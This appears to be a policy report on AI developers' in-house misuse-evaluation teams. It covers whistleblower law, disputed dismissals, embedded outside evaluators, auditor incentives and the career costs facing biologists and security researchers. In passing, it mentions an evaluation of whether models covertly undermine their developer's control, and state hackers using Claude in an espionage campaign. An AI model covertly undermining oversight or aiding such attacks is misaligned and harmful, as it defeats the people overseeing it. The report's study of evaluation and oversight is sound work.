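Developers don't appear to protect judgments about a model's risk rating as formally. Anthropic has promised that its contracts will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It released former staff from these terms in May 2024, after press reports about them.

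Employees do dissent publicly on general questions. More than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced models, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But the letter doesn't show whether the biologists at any company agreed with its last biology rating. A formal right to dissent could also become useless if managers held it against the employees who used it.

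### Disclosure to regulators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most of an in-house misuse team. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

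If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection has several gaps:

- It covers employees, so an outside consultant who tests the same model may have to rely on other laws.
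- It does not cover telling a journalist or a nonprofit.
- A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- For cyberattacks, the definition concerns a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Someone worried that criminals will direct the model themselves may find it harder to qualify.

Whistleblower law also does little about employer-aligned judgment. An expert who believes that a model is safe has nothing to disclose. An expert who privately rates a model 65 on the earlier danger scale may not consider the danger "specific and substantial", even though an unbiased colleague would raise the alarm at 60. The law is most useful when the expert is confident of the danger and the company ignores or conceals the warning.

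SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. This discourages developers from lying about their internal teams' findings, but the law doesn't require an outside evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It generally gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law, which also covers former employees and individual contractors.

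The European Union's code of practice goes furthest on outside evaluation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for developers to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter in fields with few experts, such as nuclear risk. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. In its own framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" consult external experts.

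### Resignations and dismissals

Some employees have taken their concerns public. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and was first author on its 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society.

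Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes his field as pre-training, so he did not work on a misuse team. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The News International credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

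This is far more attention than any memo to a review body gets. But Coxon's complaint was about the race between companies, which a right to appeal against a model's rating would hardly have addressed. Resignations can also make the remaining team less independent. If ten evaluators each give a danger a different whole-number rating from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. If the three most worried leave, the average falls to 4 without anyone changing their mind.

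The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI tests the protections more directly. In early October 2026, news broke that the company had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside safety groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed.

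OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it had fired had all violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three addressed an open letter to the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as before.

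The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it can also use that rule as a pretext to dismiss people who are merely awkward. SB 53 might not have settled the matter, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. Requiring written reasons for dismissals and a review by someone outside management would protect honest employees without preventing justified dismissals. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, but in November the company included METR in a new programme of outside assessments.

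### Letting outsiders examine the evidence

Most outside testing covers only the model. An outsider who can also read the company's tests, discarded results and internal arguments can judge whether the staff chose their evidence fairly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose earlier in development.

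In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of two of these agreements show how much control OpenAI keeps.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
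|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months, with six people |
| Subject | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's control |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions |

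According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its complete findings, including those on unreleased models, will go to the board's safety committee.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A dissenting biologist could therefore raise an objection with Apollo that the public never hears. But Apollo is allowed to reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

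Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but considers it short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He also argues that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak but is harder to justify for a criticism of how the company interpreted its results.

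For misuse teams, the larger gap is that these first assessments concern alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and none covers how OpenAI's experts judged biological or chemical risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having outsiders try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, a method that could extend to biology and chemistry. An assessor could take one claim from a safety case, such as "novices still fail at this step", and ask for every result that bears on it, including those the company left out. The assessor would need to be able to handle hazardous material, but SecureBio and others already do so when they test models.

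### Licensed auditors and who pays them

Congress is considering making outside review compulsory. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, would require the largest developers to retain independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, Restrepo reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). These auditors would assess each company's governance, monitoring and safeguards as well as its models.

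*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, none of which had reached the floor. In November, three representatives published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would add civil penalties, outside checks and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules.

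A licence shows that an auditor is competent, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays still has a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to remove that reason in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group in a two-year trial of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

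The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most. The central fund and random assignment would be fairly easy to copy for AI, though neither Transluce's unpaid pilot nor the FRONTIER Act's requirement to "retain" an auditor includes both. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second auditor can run Maya's 40 written problems again on the same checkpoint, just as an engineer can put another probe in a chimney, but only another expert could check her opinion that a model scoring 31 would help a novice make a pathogen. In radiological weapons, a randomly assigned expert might well be one of her former colleagues.

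## What joining costs scientists and security researchers

A randomly assigned auditor could be Maya's former colleague because experts in this small field move between companies, universities and government. Joining a developer can make some of those moves harder. A biologist who joins one may publish less, struggle to return to government, have to be careful about what she says in public, and lose the respect of some of her peers.

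Showing that these costs exist is easier than showing that they have affected anyone's career. In the table, "documented" means official texts or several independent accounts confirm the point, "reported" means individuals have described it, and "plausible" means it makes sense but nobody seems to have shown it.

| Cost | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it has affected careers |
|---|---|---|
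| Limits on publishing | Documented | Reported, by machine-learning researchers |
| Federal rules on shares and clearances | Documented | Plausible |
| Political hostility to a former employer | Documented for Anthropic | Reported in one case |
| Limits on speech | Documented | Reported |
| Criticism from peers | Documented | Plausible |
| Disturbing material and on-call work | Documented | Plausible |
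| Threats to personal safety | Reported | Plausible |

### Papers that stay unpublished

A biologist on a misuse team can't publish results that would help an attacker or a competitor. University scientists occasionally make findings too dangerous to publish, but a misuse team looks for them every day. The most interesting paper she could write would identify the exact step towards a weapon that the model helped with, and Anthropic has withheld such details since its first biology project.

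Commercial secrecy affects safer work too. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The changes made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products, and finding such weaknesses is a misuse team's job. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, based on the same report, adds that several current and former employees could publish papers only after a delay, or not at all. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

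A six-month publication delay wouldn't trouble most biologists, whose journals can take that long to review a paper. It matters more to someone who tests AI models, because the model they tested may be out of date when the paper appears.

Developers do publish some of this work, but most of the papers are about machine learning. Anthropic has described how it trains its classifiers, Google how it builds probes for Gemini that need little compute, and OpenAI how it estimated the worst that someone could do with an open-weight model. Papers like these can help an engineer apply for a university job. The biologist who wrote the rules behind a classifier may be one of many authors, and the tests she designed usually appear in a system card under the company's name. A university hiring a virologist would probably prefer someone with a few recent papers on viruses.

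Security researchers lose less than biologists do, because once a software maker has repaired a flaw, the person who found it can usually describe it in public and take the credit. Anthropic's cyber red team regularly publishes such work. A method for exploiting a weakness in the human immune system stays dangerous because nobody can repair the weakness. Nuclear specialists from the weapons laboratories may lose least, since much of their earlier work was already secret.

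The clearest individual case is Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and who left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he recalls Google Brain, the group he first joined, as by far the best place to do research in an open environment. Willison, in a post also called *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration with the difficulty of publishing after Google merged Brain into DeepMind. But Carlini went to Anthropic, initially for a year, rather than to a university, so he evidently thought another developer would give him enough freedom.

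Broader figures are consistent with his story but don't establish the cause. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies, found that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Its founder, Tom Hurd, links the decline to the publication rules. Current and former staff also told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and low morale. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, whereas people who mainly wanted to publish freely might be expected to choose universities. Zeki doesn't count misuse teams separately, so its figures are weak evidence about biologists.

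### Shares, disclosure and clearances

A tester who moves from a developer to CAISI is subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The rules are justified, since few people would trust a government test of OpenAI's model by someone who profits if it passes. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* summarizes the American method as disclosure, disqualification and divestiture.

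Disclosure is the mildest burden. Federal regulations provide for both public and confidential reports, and NIST requires CAISI's lead biologist to file a confidential report within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

Disqualification can stop an expert from doing the work she was hired for. Federal criminal law bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Suppose Maya leaves her company halfway through a four-year stock grant, with $200,000 of vested shares and $200,000 unvested. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, the unvested shares stop being a conflict once she forfeits them, but the vested ones remain one. She can't test her old employer's models until she sells those shares or gets a waiver.

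An exemption for small holdings may not help Maya. The Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002) raised the exemption's limit from $5,000 to $15,000, but the exemption applies only to publicly traded securities. If Maya's company isn't listed on a stock exchange, the exemption wouldn't cover even $1,000 of its shares. Someone from Google DeepMind could keep a few shares in Google's parent company.

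Selling the shares may mean a large tax bill. The government can issue a certificate that lets an employee postpone capital gains tax on property sold to remove a conflict. In one example from the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a Commerce Department employee can't get a certificate for shares he acquired through stock options in a company benefit plan, because his gain counts as ordinary income. CAISI is part of the same department, so a recruit with similar options would have the same problem.

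Maya's old company could offer to let her remaining $200,000 vest early, but that could disqualify her for longer. A payment of more than $10,000 may keep her out of cases involving the company for two years if the company has no existing policy or practice of offering early vesting to people who aren't entering government. Even with no shares, she would need permission during her first year to work on a case involving the company if a reasonable person might question her impartiality. Her husband's shares would count as hers, which matters if he still works there.

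The rules are also awkward for CAISI. If three people there tested models for biological risk and one couldn't test OpenAI's, the centre would have only two testers for an OpenAI release, and would be without the person who knew the company's models best. People who have worked for several developers may have several conflicts. Jacob Coxon owned no Anthropic shares when he resigned, but he still has equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

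A government scientist who joins a developer can also lose her security clearance. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a contractor's employee who goes more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance. If a similar limit applied to government scientists, a virologist who spent three years at a developer would return without the current clearance that CAISI wants its lead biologist to have. She would also have to pass a drug test. Agencies judge past drug use inconsistently, and some tolerate almost none, which the Institute thinks may deter experts in places like Silicon Valley.

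Temporary service avoids some of these difficulties. A "special government employee" can serve for up to 130 days a year and continue to receive a company salary. But the criminal law on financial interests still applies, so she may have to sell her shares, and few people seem likely to do that for a few months' work. After leaving, she may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which she took a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology interprets this rule so cautiously that its returning staff can't work on the same matter at all.

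There seems to be no public example of a biologist who wanted to move from a developer to CAISI and gave up because of these rules. The rules apply to everyone, though, and anyone who asks an ethics lawyer before joining a developer will hear about them.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job.

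Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in the first Trump administration. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes it to his Anthropic ties, while Transformer gives hostility to the company as part of the reason. It is well established that the administration dropped him within days, but the department has not confirmed the press reports about why.

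Anthropic was in unusual trouble with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". According to Fortune (2026), officials had not attacked any other technology company in this way. Burns's earlier job at OpenAI doesn't seem to have bothered anyone, and Paul Christiano, who also came from OpenAI, was still head of AI safety at CAISI months later. Not all of the government avoided Anthropic. Mitchell mentions a report that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos Preview that same month.

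Burns's case shows that an expert can lose a government job because of a former employer, at least when the job is the most visible one in the field. Burns isn't a biologist, and a virologist several levels below the director would attract much less attention, so his case doesn't establish a pattern among biologists. Some of the danger is also unrelated to working for a developer. Fall resigned after three months despite the advantage of having served in the first Trump administration. Former officials later described CAISI's difficulties to the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, but stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

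A biologist who chooses between two developers today can't know which one the next administration will dislike. If she hopes to return to government, this uncertainty is a reason to prefer the one with fewer political enemies, even if the other has the better safety team.

### What employees can say after they leave

A developer needs contracts that keep its staff from publishing dangerous test results or the details of its next model, but these contracts become a problem when they also prevent criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such agreements that May and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

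Coxon had more freedom in 2026, but leaving was still expensive. He resigned after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He lost the shares because he left early, not because he spoke out. But an employee who has doubts before their shares vest has a reason to stay quiet until they do.

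Confidentiality probably restricts a misuse team more than it restricted Coxon. He could warn about the race between companies without revealing any secrets, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. A biologist who thinks her company rated a model's risk too low can say so after she leaves, but the test results that would prove it are likely to be both confidential and hazardous. She would then be unable to publish her evidence, while the company could still publish its side of the argument.

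Google DeepMind has also restricted where people can work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its British staff had agreed not to join a competitor for up to a year after leaving, while the company kept paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, called such contracts an "abuse of power". California doesn't enforce most such agreements, so they are less of a concern for staff in San Francisco. It isn't clear whether DeepMind's chemists and nuclear specialists have them, and they presumably wouldn't prevent a move to UK AISI, which is not a competitor. But a year is a long time away for testers whose value depends on knowing the latest models.

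### Criticism from scientists, hackers and safety advocates

Some scientists think misuse teams worry about the wrong obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that past weapons programmes struggled mainly because they were poorly organised and lacked hands-on skill. Scientists who find this convincing may doubt that testing a chatbot's knowledge is a good use of a virologist's time, and the laboratory trials have not settled the argument.

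Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much harsher. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign, he accused the people behind such reports of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. He was attacking the kind of work in-house investigators do, though his own employer had released open models.

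The same report annoyed security researchers. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". UK AISI's tests of Astra have since made it very hard to doubt what models can do, but they don't show that a company reports every incident fairly. Security researchers don't always side against developers, as Katie Moussouris showed in the dispute over Fable.

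Some safety advocates believe that nobody should work for these companies. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025, called on its employees as well as its managers to stop their "reckless actions". On this view, a misuse team makes a dangerous company respectable and helps it sell the next model. Others usually reply that the company would release the model anyway, with worse safeguards. That is probably true if a single biologist refuses to join, since the company can hire another, but less so if the whole team refuses, because a company with no experts would struggle to convince drug companies or governments that its models were safe.

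These critics targeted companies and their products rather than individual biologists. Nobody seems to have checked whether universities reject applicants from misuse teams, or whether other scientists trust their papers less. There is some evidence that working for a developer is respectable, at least for scientists who are already famous. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, according to Nolan, and other researchers from his old protein team soon followed. None of them needed to worry about their academic records, but a young virologist might.

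### Disturbing material and personal safety

Investigators have the most unpleasant daily work. Anthropic wants its analyst for radiological and nuclear harms to take on-call duty and to have the "emotional resilience" to deal with potentially disturbing content over time, though it doesn't describe the content. Some content moderators have suffered badly from watching violent images and videos, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A nuclear specialist probably reads mostly text, so the job may be more like that of a counter-terrorism analyst, who reads about planned attacks for years. Biologists who design tests seem to avoid most of these strains.

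Employees may also have to think about their own safety. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an apparent threat to its offices, and had advised them to take off their badges when they left. That threat concerned the company in general, but misuse teams have an additional reason to be careful, because a criminal or a foreign intelligence service might want their knowledge of weapons and of ways to get around safeguards. There seem to be no public reports of anyone approaching them for it.

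### What they get in return

Many experts will think joining is worth these drawbacks. A developer offers a higher salary than government does and early access to models, which no university has. It also offers a chance to get a fault in a model fixed within weeks, while a professor's journal article about the same fault might appear after the model has been replaced.

The job has also become a career. Few companies employed anyone to do this work before 2023, but a biologist can now join a developer as a tester, lead a team and move to a rival. She gains the experience of testing AI systems that CAISI requires of its lead biologist, but the shares she receives from the developer would complicate her work at CAISI.

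Whether joining is worthwhile depends largely on career stage. A professor with tenure can take leave, as Aleksander Mądry did to run Preparedness, and return to the same post. Three years with few papers could end the academic career of a researcher still looking for a first permanent university job. A government scientist close to retirement has little reason to worry about being able to return to government.

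### Who stays away

If people weigh these costs differently, the experts who join will not be typical of their field. Suppose there are 100 qualified biologists, of whom 40 care most about publishing, 30 about public service and 30 about neither. A developer offers all of them a job, and 10% of the first group, 20% of the second and 50% of the third accept. The resulting team has 25 people, and 15 of them (60%) come from the third group, which makes up 30% of the field.

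Such a team might be competent, but its members would be less likely than others in their profession to press the company to publish an awkward result, and fewer would leave for CAISI and take their knowledge of the company's methods with them. These differences would add to a selection effect that may already make the team more comfortable with releasing models than other worried biologists are.

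The sorting has some advantages. A scientist who feels bound to publish everything is a poor choice for work on hazardous information. Researchers who stay in universities and government can check the companies from outside if they get access to the models. And someone who gives up a promising academic career to join a misuse team may care more about the danger than someone who gives up nothing to join.

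Politics may have a similar effect. Fortune reports that Anthropic's employees and recruits see the company's refusal to flatter the White House as a point in its favour. People attracted by this are unlikely to want a job in the current administration, so the barrier that Burns met matters little to them. It matters more to a biodefence official who would like to spend two years at a developer and then return to government, and who could best explain developers and government to each other.

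There is little evidence for any of this. Hurd believes that the more research-minded staff at DeepMind are looking elsewhere, but those people had already joined, so their example doesn't show whether the costs kept others from applying. The costs also don't seem to have left developers short of staff overall. By Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, though that figure doesn't show how many were biologists or security researchers.

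Developers could ask experts who turn down job offers why they did so, and publish the answers by field. If many biologists cited concerns about their academic records, a company could credit its biologists by name in system cards and set a date for deciding which of their results were safe to publish. Company shares would be harder to deal with, because a special exception for employees entering government might disqualify them from the cases they understood best.
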